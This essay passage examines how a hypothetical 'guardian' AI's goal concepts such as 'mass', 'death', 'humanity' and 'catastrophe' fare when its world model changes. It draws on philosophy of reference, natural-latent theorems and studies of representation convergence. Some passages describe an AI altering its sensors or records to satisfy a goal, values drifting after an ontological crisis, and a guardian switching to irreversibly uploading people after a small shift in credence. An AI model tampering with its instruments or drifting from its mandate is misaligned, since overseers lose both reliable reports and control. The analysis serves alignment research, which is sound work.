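According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field concluded that Newton's "mass" partially refers to both relativistic mass and rest mass. On this view, a sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on every reading, false if it is false on every reading, and otherwise neither.

| Newtonian statement | Read as rest mass | Read as relativistic mass | Verdict |
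|---|---|---|---|
| Seen from Earth, the Sun has more mass than the Moon | True | True | True |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| Mass is the same for every observer | True | False | Neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is the same for every observer | False | False | False |

The last statement is false, although neither half is false on its own. This result is sensible because Newton's theory was wrong whichever quantity he meant. Partial reference is also different from our not knowing which quantity he meant. If Field is right, no lost notebook of Newton's could tell us, because Newton never distinguished between the quantities.

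Some philosophers think that one of the two quantities, rest mass or relativistic mass, is a better candidate for what Newton meant by "mass". Most physics textbooks now use the word for rest mass, and Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit*, argues against the claim that its reference changed between Newtonian mechanics and relativity. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, takes mass to be a body's resistance to acceleration, which increases as the body approaches the speed of light, so he regards relativistic mass as an integral part of relativity. Current usage doesn't settle what Newton meant, because physicists adopted it after learning that there were two quantities to choose between.

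Norton believes that "mass" kept its reference because no similar property existed for it to refer to instead. He compares this to counting coins by weight. If each coin weighs about 5 grams and a bag of them weighs 51, we conclude that the bag holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Similarly, a word can keep its reference despite mistakes in a theory if its possible referents are far apart. Newton's theory and Einstein's give the Moon practically the same mass, and Norton thinks this is enough for "mass" to refer to the same property in both. This explains well why "mass" didn't stop referring altogether. But relativity contains two quantities that "mass" could refer to, and for the Moon, as seen from Earth, they differ by only about six parts in a trillion, so the two theories' agreement about the Moon isn't evidence for one over the other.

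Papineau (1996) gives a more general reply in *Theory-Dependent Terms*. He accepts that nothing seems to determine which of a theory's assumptions define its terms, so the definitions are imprecise. But he argues that this doesn't normally make the terms' reference indeterminate. "Mass" could be an exception because two quantities that had always seemed to be one differ at high speeds. A word might therefore work well for centuries and become indeterminate in practice only when someone encounters a case where its possible referents differ.

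### Kuhn's incommensurability

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn drew a more radical conclusion from such examples. At low speeds, relativity gives equations that look like Newton's, but Kuhn denied that these are Newton's laws, because the symbols still stand for Einstein's quantities. He extended the point to ordinary words. In a passage that Norton quotes, Kuhn writes about the people who called Copernicus mad for saying that the Earth moves: "Part of what they meant by 'earth' was fixed position."

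Kuhn called such theories incommensurable, meaning that supporters of both have no neutral language in which they can state everything they believe. They can still learn each other's language, as translators do. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he describes repeatedly finding passages in old scientific texts, including Aristotle's and Newton's, that made no sense to him as a modern reader. Other readers had usually ignored these passages or attributed them to error and ignorance.

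Paul Feyerabend, who introduced incommensurability at about the same time, used temperature as an example. In the older theory of heat, heat never flows by itself from a cold body to a hot one. In the statistical theory it occasionally does, though usually on a scale too small to notice. Feyerabend inferred that the two theories have different concepts of temperature. Norton replies that in both theories the word refers to the same quantity, the one that determines whether two bodies in contact will change each other's thermal state.

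Pärnpuu applies Feyerabend's idea to artificial agents and considers the resulting problem the hardest kind of ontological crisis. An agent that replaced Newton's physics with Einstein's would have to reinterpret "mass" wherever its goals used the word. He thinks the agent couldn't do this by logic or further observation alone and would need some understanding of the theories.

The examples don't show that every change of theory changes the reference of every word. If it did, hardly any goal could survive even a minor discovery. Friedman observes that claims of incommensurability seem to identify a word's meaning with its role in a theory, and he starts from reference instead. Copernicus and his critics disagreed about whether the Earth moves, but they were referring to the same planet. Raatikainen describes the related proposal that people can compare two theories as long as the words have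 the same reference, even if their meanings have changed, though many philosophers of science reject the causal theory that usually supports it. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* takes the middle position that the reference of such terms can change, but that Kuhn's side hasn't conclusively shown that it does.

### Laudan's list and Worrall's reply

*A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) lists twelve theories that were once successful but whose central terms, as far as we can now tell, referred to nothing, including those of the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the bodily humours, phlogiston, caloric, vital forces and the optical aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. One success of the aether theory came from Augustin Fresnel's version, which implied that a round disc's shadow should have a bright spot in the middle. Siméon Denis Poisson derived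 this as an objection to the theory, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Laudan also mentions theories whose terms did refer but which failed for a long time, such as the theory that continents move.

A guardian AI's world model could therefore predict extremely well and still contain central terms that refer to nothing. Laudan's list doesn't show how often this happens, since he picked the examples to make his point. Theorists introduced most of the nonexistent entities to explain something people already had a word for. Doctors gave up the humours but still treated fevers, and biologists who stopped believing in vital forces went on studying living things.

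In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall replied that a theory's mathematical structure often survives even if its entities don't. Fresnel had used the aether to work out how strongly glass reflects light. For light polarised at right angles to the plane that contains the incoming and reflected rays, the size of the reflected wave, as a fraction of the incoming one, is

sin(i − r) / sin(i + r).

Here i is the angle at which the light arrives and r is the angle at which it continues through the glass, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. For ordinary glass and an i of 45 degrees, the fraction is about 0.30, so about 9% of the light's energy bounces back. In James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, light consists of changing electric and magnetic fields, but the formula is the same.

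Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories*, thinks that defences of this kind, including Worrall's, succeed only by conceding too much. They also rely heavily on hindsight, since it's easier to identify the durable part of a theory after its replacement has arrived. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes a test that physicists could apply earlier, which is whether they can specify what a term refers to under the conditions where the theory is known to be accurate.

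Worrall's reply is of limited help to someone designing a guardian, because the guardian's goal would concern people, not equations. De Blanc's translation method preserves as much structure as it can, but it still gave stored people only about a third of the value of living ones.

### "Death" and "humanity"

On the causal view, "death" refers to whatever condition the known dead are in, and "humanity" to whatever kind the known human beings belong to. A discovery can then correct a classification. In the eighteenth century, rescuers learned to revive some drowned people whom bystanders had taken for dead. The bystanders had been wrong, and people could accept this without changing the meaning of "dead".

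Ventilators raised a question that looks more like Field's. Until the mid-twentieth century, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function always stopped within a short time of one another. Ventilators could then keep the heart beating in a body whose brain had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors count such patients as dead, and most American states later wrote a similar standard into law. The older cases fitted both views, so supporters could say that death had always been the loss of brain function, and opponents could say that it had always been the loss of heartbeat.

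In December 2013, doctors in California declared Jahi McMath, a thirteen-year-old girl, dead under the brain-death standard. Her family moved her, still on a ventilator, to New Jersey, where the law lets people reject that standard on religious grounds. Her California death certificate is dated 2013, and her New Jersey one is dated 2018. A neurologist disputed the original diagnosis, and evidence about her brain could help resolve that dispute. But New Jersey would have treated her as alive even if the diagnosis was correct, and such evidence could not have shown which state had the right law.

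"Humanity" has the same problem as "cat". Every known human being is a member of *Homo sapiens*, a living organism, a thinking and feeling person and a native of Earth, so the known cases don't determine which of these kinds the word names. Even good evidence can leave such questions open. Geneticists have sequenced the Neanderthal genome and found that Neanderthals had children with our ancestors, but researchers still disagree about whether to classify them as a separate species.

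Suppose "humanity" partially refers both to a population of organisms and to a collection of psychological patterns. If an asteroid leaves no people and no scans, "humanity has ended" is true on both readings, so by Field's rule it is true. If a machine destructively scans everyone and a computer runs the results, the sentence is true on one reading and false on the other, so it is neither true nor false. A guardian could know everything about brains, computers and the history of the word and still not find an answer. It could choose a reading, but it would be misleading to report that choice as a discovery.

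Olson would reject the comparison with mass. He thinks it is a fact that people are material things and can't become programs, and if he is right, a guardian could discover this. Other facts could also narrow the choice, since many people would stop counting scans as survivors if they learned that the scans felt nothing. Field's argument applies only to any disagreement that remains after such discoveries.

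### Known cases and new ones

Everyday words have usually continued to apply to the things people already used them for. The liquid in lakes was still water after chemists worked out what it was made of, and the sick were still sick after doctors abandoned the theory of humours. "Planet" is one exception. It once covered the Sun and the Moon, which wander across the sky, but not the Earth. After Copernicus, astronomers added the Earth and dropped the Sun and the Moon.

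It is often unclear whether a word covers a new case until someone decides. In 2006, after telescopes had found several bodies like Pluto beyond Neptune, the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Supporters and opponents of the definition largely agreed about Pluto's size and orbit. A guardian's designers could therefore reasonably expect "human" to still cover the people alive today after the guardian's theory of physics changes, but they should be much less confident that it will cover people whom a machine has stored, copied or merged.

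Even the expectation about people alive today rests on narrow evidence, because all these changes of theory happened among human scientists, who had similar senses and needs. Priestley and Lavoisier disagreed about what burning is, but they could both watch a candle flare up in the same gas, and both had to breathe. After chemists abandoned the phlogiston theory, people still saw flames and still had reasons to want a word for them. An AI that learned through other sensors, and didn't need to drink or stay warm, might have less reason to keep the old groupings.

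## Whether different world models share concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that many different learners in the same environment settle on roughly the same high-level concepts. If it is true, an AI with unfamiliar sensors and no need for food or warmth would probably still have concepts much like "tree" and "dog". It might also have one like "person", and keep it when its model of physics changed. The designers of a guardian AI could then worry less that its instructions would come to refer to something different.

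### Reasons for and against

The way people learn words is some evidence that different world models share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a few examples. A baby who has heard "dog" three times can't have ruled out everything else the word might mean, so she must already have sorted the world into a fairly short list of candidates. Other people must have similar lists, or language wouldn't work.

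On the other side, the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that two theories can make exactly the same predictions even if their internal structures are completely different. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes three reasons an AI's concepts might differ from ours. There may be many good ways to divide up the world, and we may use ours because of human needs and human brains. An AI built for hard scientific problems may invent concepts that work better than ours. And if the world is fundamentally very strange, more accurate models of it will be strange too.

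According to the essay, these pressures will probably affect some concepts more than others. Since ancient Greece, people have replaced their concepts of fundamental physics but kept much the same concept of a dog, and a very advanced AI might have no better way to recognise dogs. Concepts that people invent for a purpose, such as "pawn" in chess, are less likely to be shared, because nobody would think of a pawn without wanting to play the game. "Person" looks like an everyday concept, like "dog", while "existential catastrophe" looks more like "pawn", since philosophers introduced it to help set priorities.

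### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when one agent's concept must be available to another. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same environment. They observe two parts of it, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probability to everything they might see there. Each model also contains latent variables, which are quantities not observed directly that explain the observations, and Alice's may be nothing like Bob's.

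A coin's bias, meaning how often it tends to land heads, is a latent variable that approximately meets the two conditions for being a natural latent.

One condition is mediation, which means that the parts are independent of each other once you know the variable. Ten heads in a row would normally make you expect another, because they suggest that the coin favours heads. But if you already knew that it lands heads 60% of the time, they would tell you nothing about the next flip. With Λ for the latent variable, the condition is

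P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

The other condition is redundancy, which means that you can still recover the variable when any one part is left out. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, you would estimate its bias at 0.6. If you lost the record of one flip, your estimate would be either 0.5996 or 0.6006.

The proofs use a stricter version of redundancy, in which each part must be enough by itself. A single flip reveals very little about the bias, so it helps to group the flips into two parts, the first 500 and the last 500. With only two parts, the stricter version is the same as the weaker one, in which any one part can be left out, because leaving out one part leaves just the other.

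If Alice's variable is a natural latent, and the two parts X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's variable, then Bob's variable determines Alice's. X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's variable, so they share that information. Bob's variable has to account for everything they share, or they would not be independent given its value. Bob may describe the coin by its shape and the distribution of its metal and never think about its bias, but those facts would have to determine the bias.

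Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use a complete record of X₁ as his latent variable. Once he knows X₁, X₂ gives him no further information about it, so mediation holds trivially. If Alice's variable is to be recoverable from whatever Bob uses, it must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone. Bob could also use a record of X₂, so her variable must be recoverable from X₂ alone too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

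The theorem also allows for small errors. In one example, Carol has a coin that is equally likely to have any bias from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The two results match about 98% of the time, since they are likely to differ only if the coin is nearly fair. Someone who has seen one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other result, where a fair coin toss has one bit. The theorem implies that someone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

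### Carrying a concept into a new theory

Suppose Alice is a scientist with an old theory, and Bob is a scientist with the theory that replaces it. Alice studies a gas that has settled to an even temperature. She can determine the temperature of the rest of the gas from any small region. Once she knows the temperature, she can learn practically nothing about the motion of the molecules in one region from their detailed motion in a distant one. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent. Any later theory that makes the same predictions about two regions, and fully explains the connection between them, must contain enough information to determine the temperature.

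Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the conditions to check, before the next theory is known, whether a concept is likely to last. De Blanc's method requires both the old and new models. The designers of a guardian could check in advance whether "human being" is a natural latent over things that any future theory would have to predict, such as where people go and what they say. They would still have to find the concept in the guardian's new model, because the theorem guarantees only that the model contains the information.

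The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, and scientists often replace a theory because its successor makes different ones. But the two theories need to agree only about the parts in question. Newton's and Einstein's physics make almost identical predictions about slow-moving bodies, but that doesn't settle whether "mass" should refer to rest mass or relativistic mass at high speeds.

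Alice and Bob also have to divide what they observe into the same parts. This is easy for two people watching a coin, but it could be much harder for an AI whose new physics had no separate places or times.

### Organisms, persons and harm

"Organism" seems a fairly good candidate for a natural latent. You can read the same genome from a drop of blood or a hair root, and once you know whose body they came from and how healthy it is, examining one helps you little in predicting the other. But a variable can meet the conditions without being the one people care about. Laboratories still grow cells descended from the tumour that killed Henrietta Lacks in 1951, and those cells carry much of her genome, but nobody thinks she is alive.

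"Person" is also plausible, because a friend's character and memories show in what she says on different days. So far, a person's mind has never left their body, so "Is this the same body?" and "Is this the same mind?" have almost always had the same answer. Wentworth and Lorell prove that two natural latents over the same observations determine each other's values. An animalist and a supporter of the pattern view could therefore translate each other's descriptions of nearly everyone who has ever lived, and still disagree about people a machine had scanned. The theorem covers only situations that meet its conditions, and a new technology can create situations that don't, as ventilators did.

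"Harm" is a worse candidate for a shared concept. When a treatment kills a patient, the observable evidence may not show whether the patient would have recovered without it, so redundancy fails. The result from Richens and colleagues implies that Alice and Bob could agree about every observation and still disagree about the harm. "Injury" is a better candidate, because a broken leg shows both on an X-ray and in how someone walks.

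Concepts that depend on what people want raise a similar problem. A weed is a plant that grows where the gardener doesn't want it, so you can't tell whether a dandelion is a weed by examining its leaves or roots. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could reply that a good model of a garden includes the gardener. She shows which plants she considers weeds by what she says and what she pulls up, so an AI that predicted her behaviour would have a reason to learn the concept.

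This reply also works for "harm" as long as people agree about what is harmful, but they don't agree about destructive scanning. An AI that predicted everyone's reactions perfectly would know who disagreed with whom, but would still have no single human concept of harm to apply.

### Similarities between neural networks

A neural network represents each input, such as a picture or a sentence, as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for inputs it treats as similar. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text.

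One way to test whether two models share concepts is to give 1,024 pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each picture, researchers list the ten pictures nearest to it in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model, then measure how much the two lists overlap. If the models share concepts, a photograph of a lighthouse that is close to photographs of piers and cliffs should have a caption close to theirs. Unrelated representations would overlap by about 1% on average. Huh and colleagues reported that the overlap and other measures of similarity increased as the models improved.

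In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the test with 204 pairs of models and argued that some of this similarity is spurious. Bigger networks use longer lists of numbers, and several common measures give higher similarity scores to longer lists even when the lists are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers have more chances to match by luck.

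To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures and captions no longer belonged together, and measured the similarity again many times. They counted only similarity above a threshold τ that about 95% of the shuffled scores fell below. If s is the original score and 1 is a perfect match, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

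They then checked how closely each measure correlated with the language models' capability. The correction lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the overall arrangement of all the inputs, but left it near 0.85 for the overlap between nearest neighbours. As the language models became more capable, the networks became more alike in which inputs they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them.

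Other researchers dispute parts of this. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that Gröger and colleagues' correction to the best-match scores could have removed the trend, so networks may still be converging in their overall arrangement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

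*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 items to millions, and the overlap between vision and language models' nearest neighbours fell. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a dog may be any other dogs, but in a huge one they may be dogs in the same pose, while the nearest neighbours of its caption are captions with similar wording. The overlap stayed stable when the comparison included the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a small fixed number of items. Pictures and text therefore seem to produce similar broad groupings but different fine ones.

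*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that networks converge as overwhelming, but says researchers disagree about what the networks converge towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, partly because the similarity may reflect spurious correlations. Shared training data may also explain some of the similarity, since people took most of the photographs and wrote most of the text. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly tested the hypothesis on models that predict the effects of actions, as a guardian's world model would have to.

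How models represent things unlike their training data matters most for a guardian. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. Their representations were very similar across a wide range of chemical systems, even when the models had learned from different datasets. But given structures vastly different from those they had trained on, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information. These representations were still alike in a sense, but because they lacked information.

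A person in storage would be at least as unfamiliar to a network trained only on examples of living and dead people. Even if a thousand networks represented stored people as similar to sleeping ones, that would not show that stored people are alive, or how a network would classify them after its theory of what people are had changed.

### How language models answer philosophers' questions

We can at least ask language models directly what they would count as survival. In *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, Satron (2025) gave five models 40 questions from that survey, in which human philosophers were divided over the teleporter. Satron asked the models how they would answer if they had opinions. All five chose the psychological view of personal identity and answered that mental states are physical. The table shows some questions on which they differed.

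| Model | Teleporter | Time | Ethical theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Survival | All times equally real | Duties |
| GPT-4o | Death | Objective present | Virtues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Survival | All times equally real | Virtues |
| Gemini 1.5 | Survival | Leans towards all times equally real | Consequences and duties |
| Grok-2 | Survival | All times equally real | Consequences |

GPT-4o endorsed the psychological view but answered that the teleporter kills because the new body is a replica. A guardian that reasoned like GPT-4o might stop a scanning machine that the other models would allow. Satron reported only one set of answers from each model, so some differences could be due to chance. Newer models have since replaced all five.

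Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the philosopher David Freeborn gave the same survey to various models and found that they often agreed with each other on questions that divide philosophers. He warns that a model may be playing a role and may change its answers under pressure in conversation.

Models also underestimate disagreement when they imitate people. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, asked seven models to answer as 277 philosophers would, based on details such as their specialisms and where they had studied. The real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the simulated ones. A guardian that consulted simulated philosophers about scanning could therefore conclude that philosophers agree when they don't.

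Models that agree on abstract questions may still behave differently. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a test of leading models on 100 everyday ethical dilemmas. Claude models refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok did almost anything users asked.

The evidence on whether models give stable answers is mixed. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews studies in which models changed their answers to questions about politics or values when the questions were reworded or the options reordered. Larger models were generally more consistent. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, rewording switched an answer between right and wrong for up to 23% of the questions. But *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five recent model families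 ten moral scenarios, each in two wordings, and every model reached the same verdict on at least nine. With only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be much lower. These studies concerned politics, facts and morals, so they are only indirect evidence about teleporters.

Even perfectly stable answers from language models would be little evidence of how a system would answer after revising physics. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) describes language models as "primarily retrospective", because their answers reflect the views in their training text, which includes decades of discussion of Parfit's teleporter. Agreement among models trained on the same text adds little to what the text already contains, and it doesn't show how they would answer after a discovery that made the text obsolete.

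### Whether a scientific AI must be open to new values

*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (Gillis, 2016) argues that an AI that could make such discoveries might be unable to keep its values fixed. The paper is responding to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Its argument has roughly these steps.

1. Pioneering science causes ontological crises.
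2. People usually survive these crises because they have no single, fixed utility function. Someone's concerns in the morning differ slightly from their concerns in the evening, and they also imagine other people's points of view. When a new theory arrives, these different perspectives each respond to it, and the results merge.
3. If this is the only way through an ontological crisis, any mind that can do pioneering science must be open to changes in its values.
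4. An AI rigidly devoted to making paperclips therefore couldn't do the science it would need to overpower humanity. An AI that could do the science would drift towards some other goal first.

Gillis was writing about dangerous AI, but the argument would apply equally to an AI guardian. A guardian too rigidly devoted to humanity couldn't understand a radically new physics, and one flexible enough to understand it might stop protecting people.

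The weak point is the "if" in the third step. Dai described another way to handle a crisis, in which one keeps the everyday model for one's values and consults physics only when useful. Physicists who accepted quantum mechanics in the 1920s changed their minds about what their children were made of, but there is no sign that they loved them less. An agent can also restate a goal without changing it. If it wants to keep a room warm and its concept of temperature is a natural latent, it can express the same goal in any new theory that meets the theorem's conditions.

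Gillis's argument is stronger where no such restatement exists. If a guardian's goal covers only the living and the dead, it has to adopt some attitude to people in storage, and its old values don't determine which one. Still, it could decide how to treat them without caring any less about everyone else.

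## Defining catastrophe so that the definition survives a change of theory

The designers of a guardian AI could try to settle such questions in advance in how they define catastrophe. They can't list every theory the guardian might adopt, but they could choose wording that depends as little as possible on any one theory, or include a rule for cases where theories disagree.

### Six ways to write the definition

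Three possible definitions describe what a catastrophe is.

- Known cases: an event is a catastrophe if it is the same kind of event as those on a list (an asteroid impact, a pandemic or a nuclear war that kills everyone) and happens to the same kind of beings as the people alive when the guardian started work.
- Role: an event is a catastrophe if it permanently takes away humanity's ability to live, to make its own choices or to recover from setbacks.
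- Everyday observables: an event is a catastrophe if, from then on, nobody looking around the Earth could find people who breathe, talk, eat and raise children.

Another three are rules for what to do when theories give different verdicts.

- Averaging: each theory assigns the event a loss between 0 (nothing) and 1 (everything). The guardian multiplies each loss by its credence in the theory, meaning its degree of belief, and adds up the results. The event is a catastrophe if the sum is above a fixed limit, such as one half.
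- Veto: an event is a catastrophe if at least one live theory counts it as one. A theory is live if the guardian's credence in it is above a fixed floor.
- Acceptance: an event is a catastrophe if the reading now in force counts it as one or doesn't cover it. When the guardian adopts a new theory, it may propose a new reading, which comes into force only if people accept it.

The known-cases wording relies on the causal view of reference, on which samples can fix a kind before anyone understands it. The observables wording relies on the rule that Arbital calls "saving the phenomena", by which any future physics will have to allow for the people in the street today. Averaging, the veto and acceptance can't work alone, because the first two need verdicts to combine and acceptance needs a first reading that people can later revise.

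### The verdicts on four cases

The table applies the six definitions to the four test cases: destructive scanning, extinction in most quantum branches, the loss of the Earth in an infinite universe, and the shutdown of a simulation.

| Is it a catastrophe? | Scanning | Branching | Infinity | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases | Unclear | Yes, in branches where people die | Yes | Probably |
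| Role | No, if the software people can live, choose and recover | Yes, in branches where people die | Yes | Yes |
| Everyday observables | Yes | Yes, in branches where people die | Yes | Unclear |
| Averaging | Depends on credence in the pattern view | Depends on credence in survival in some branch | Undefined if any theory's loss is | Yes, on most theories |
| Veto | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptance | Yes, unless people accept a new reading | Yes, unless people accept a new reading | Yes, unless people accept a new reading | Yes, unless people accept a new reading |

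The definitions that describe a catastrophe agree when the universe is infinite because they concern the people on this planet, and discovering other planets changes nothing about those people. Averaging across theories fails in an infinite universe if one theory measures the loss as a share of all the value in the universe. A share of an infinite total is undefined, so the whole sum is undefined too, even if the guardian gives that theory a credence of only 1%. Designers could avoid this by requiring every theory to measure losses against humanity's own prospects, as Greaves does.

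In the branching case, averaging can produce a strange result even if the guardian weights the branches by measure. Suppose humanity dies in 90% of the measure, and the guardian has 60% credence in the view that survival in some branch is enough. On that view there is no loss, so the average loss is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. This is below the limit of one half, so the guardian wouldn't classify the event as a catastrophe.

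The observables wording doesn't fit shutdown well because it refers to what people could find afterwards. A camera could go on filming empty streets after an asteroid strike, but a shutdown would leave no streets or cameras and, from the inside, no later time in which to find anything. A better version would require ordinary observations to continue, so that their stopping would count as a failure.

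The wordings differ most on scanning. The streets would be empty, so the observables wording counts it as a catastrophe however well the software people are doing. The role wording doesn't, provided that they really live and choose. The list of observables also needs care in Sauchelli's case of people who replace everything but their brains, because they might talk and raise children without breathing or eating. If someone had included "breathe" in the list, perhaps only to make the description vivid, the definition would imply that humanity had not survived.

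### Cases, roles and hidden losses

We can't tell from a list of known catastrophes which of their features matter, just as we can't tell from the known human beings what "humanity" covers. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) uses the term "value splintering" for a goal becoming invalid because features that occurred together in an AI's training examples no longer occur together in the world. The list is also limited to smaller disasters and imagined ones, because human extinction has never happened.

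The list can still help the guardian notice that it has reached an unfamiliar case. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that avoids unprecedented events even if its designers can't specify which ones worry them. The agent selects its most probable world models until they cover more than a set share of its belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among those models. Sometimes it defers to a mentor instead, who may be a human, but this becomes less likely over time.

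Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any event in a suitable class, designers can set the share high enough that the agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The agent doesn't have to know whether the event is bad. This is an advantage for a guardian facing a new technology, but it could also keep the agent from being the first to do something good, such as curing ageing. In their scheme the mentor can still take such a step, so people would have to go first. The general version of the agent requires far too much computation to build.

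The role wording avoids some of the puzzles about what a person is. Nobody can live, choose or recover in an archive of scans that is never run, so such an archive is a catastrophe whether or not the stored people technically exist. But roles also depend on a world model. *Low impact agency* (2023) makes this point about instructions to have little impact on the world. An agent has to estimate its impact with its own model, and revising the model can change which acts seem important. For example, someone who loses their religious faith may stop seeing private blasphemy as momentous. Similarly, a guardian that came to regard all human choices as the output of a program might conclude that nobody had ever been able to choose.

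The rescue principle is a partial answer. If choosing turns out to consist of computation, the guardian should by default keep protecting it. But the principle doesn't specify who must live, choose and recover, and a civilisation of AIs could also do these things.

A definition of catastrophe based on everyday observables can leave out a loss that no one can see. If people were scanned and moved into lifelike robot bodies, visitors might see them talking and raising children even if none of them felt anything. An AI could also tamper with the instruments. The AI in *Concept Extrapolation*, for example, has to reduce the carbon dioxide its sensors record, so it could alter the sensors.

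In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) show why more data may not identify the right theory of harm. They compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the records show harm. While the recording system works, the two theories make the same predictions, so no observation favours either. If the system fails, the data will favour the wrong theory because they come from the records.

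Designers could respond by using observables to identify a catastrophe but not to rule one out. If people disappear from the streets, the guardian must treat this as a catastrophe, but their presence doesn't prove that all is well. Bengio and colleagues also suggest continuing to consider both theories. If tampering with the records is harmful under the theory about real harm, the AI can try to avoid the first instance, before the records become unreliable.

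### Averaging and the decision to upload

Averaging lets a guardian act without committing itself to one theory. Suppose that leaving people biological carries a 5% risk of extinction, and that uploading everyone cuts the risk to 0.1%. If animalism is true, however, uploading kills everyone. With a credence of c in the pattern view and 1 − c in animalism, the expected loss from uploading is

0.001c + (1 − c) = 1 − 0.999c.

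This is less than 0.05 if c is greater than 0.95/0.999, or about 95.1%.

| Credence in the pattern view | Expected loss if people stay biological | Expected loss if everyone uploads | Averaging recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 10.1% | Staying biological |
| 95% | 5% | 5.1% | Staying biological |
| 95.2% | 5% | 4.9% | Uploading |
| 99% | 5% | 1.1% | Uploading |

A rise in the guardian's credence in the pattern view from 95% to 95.2% is enough to make it stop protecting eight billion bodies and start destroying them. One slightly persuasive argument, favouring the pattern view by a factor of about 1.04, could cause that rise. The guardian would also switch to uploading after an ordinary change in its predictions, if its credence stayed at 95% but its estimate of the risk to biological people rose from 5% to 5.2%.

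A supporter of averaging could say that the switch hardly matters, because the two policies are almost equally good near the threshold. That is a fair reply for reversible decisions, but if the guardian uploaded everyone and its credence fell back to 95% a year later, it could not undo the uploads. The reply also assumes that the guardian's credence is the probability that the pattern view is true. If Field's argument applies to "survival" and there is no fact about which reading is correct, 95% isn't that probability, and the guardian needs some other justification for its weights.

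The strongest objection to averaging is that it requires a common scale of value. The calculation above assumes that losing humanity is equally bad on both theories. But a supporter of the pattern view might count future software people as part of humanity, and so think that far more is at stake. If the loss of humanity is k times as bad on the pattern view as on animalism, averaging recommends uploading when

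c / (1 − c) > 0.95 / (0.049k).

If k is 10, the threshold falls from 95.1% to about 66%, and if k is 100, it falls to about 16%. At the 16% threshold, a guardian could upload everyone even if it considered animalism much more likely than the pattern view.

One way to put the theories on a common scale is to adjust each theory's values so that they are spread equally widely over the available options. Here, the 4.9-point advantage of uploading on the pattern view would count as much as the 95-point advantage of staying biological on animalism. The guardian would then upload everyone as soon as its credence in the pattern view passed 50%. Adjusting over a wider range of options would give a different threshold. It seems simpler to stipulate, as the original calculation does, that losing everyone now alive is equally bad on every theory. This is defensible because the same people are at risk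 on both theories, but it is a moral choice the designers have to make.

### Letting one theory veto an act

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the case for caution with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. The correct member could be outvoted, but if the committee always trusts whoever predicts the most harm, it will never underestimate the danger.

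Under a veto of this kind, uploading everyone counts as a catastrophe as long as animalism is live, so the veto blocks it whether the guardian's credence in the pattern view is 95% or 99.9%. But this stability depends on the minimum credence a theory needs to count as live. If that minimum is 1%, animalism no longer blocks uploading once credence in the pattern view passes 99%. Cohen and Hutter's rule has a similar threshold. An agent that considered theories only until they covered more than 95% of its belief would include animalism if its credence in the pattern view were 95%, but ignore it at 95.2%. Their rule is therefore hardly more stable than averaging.

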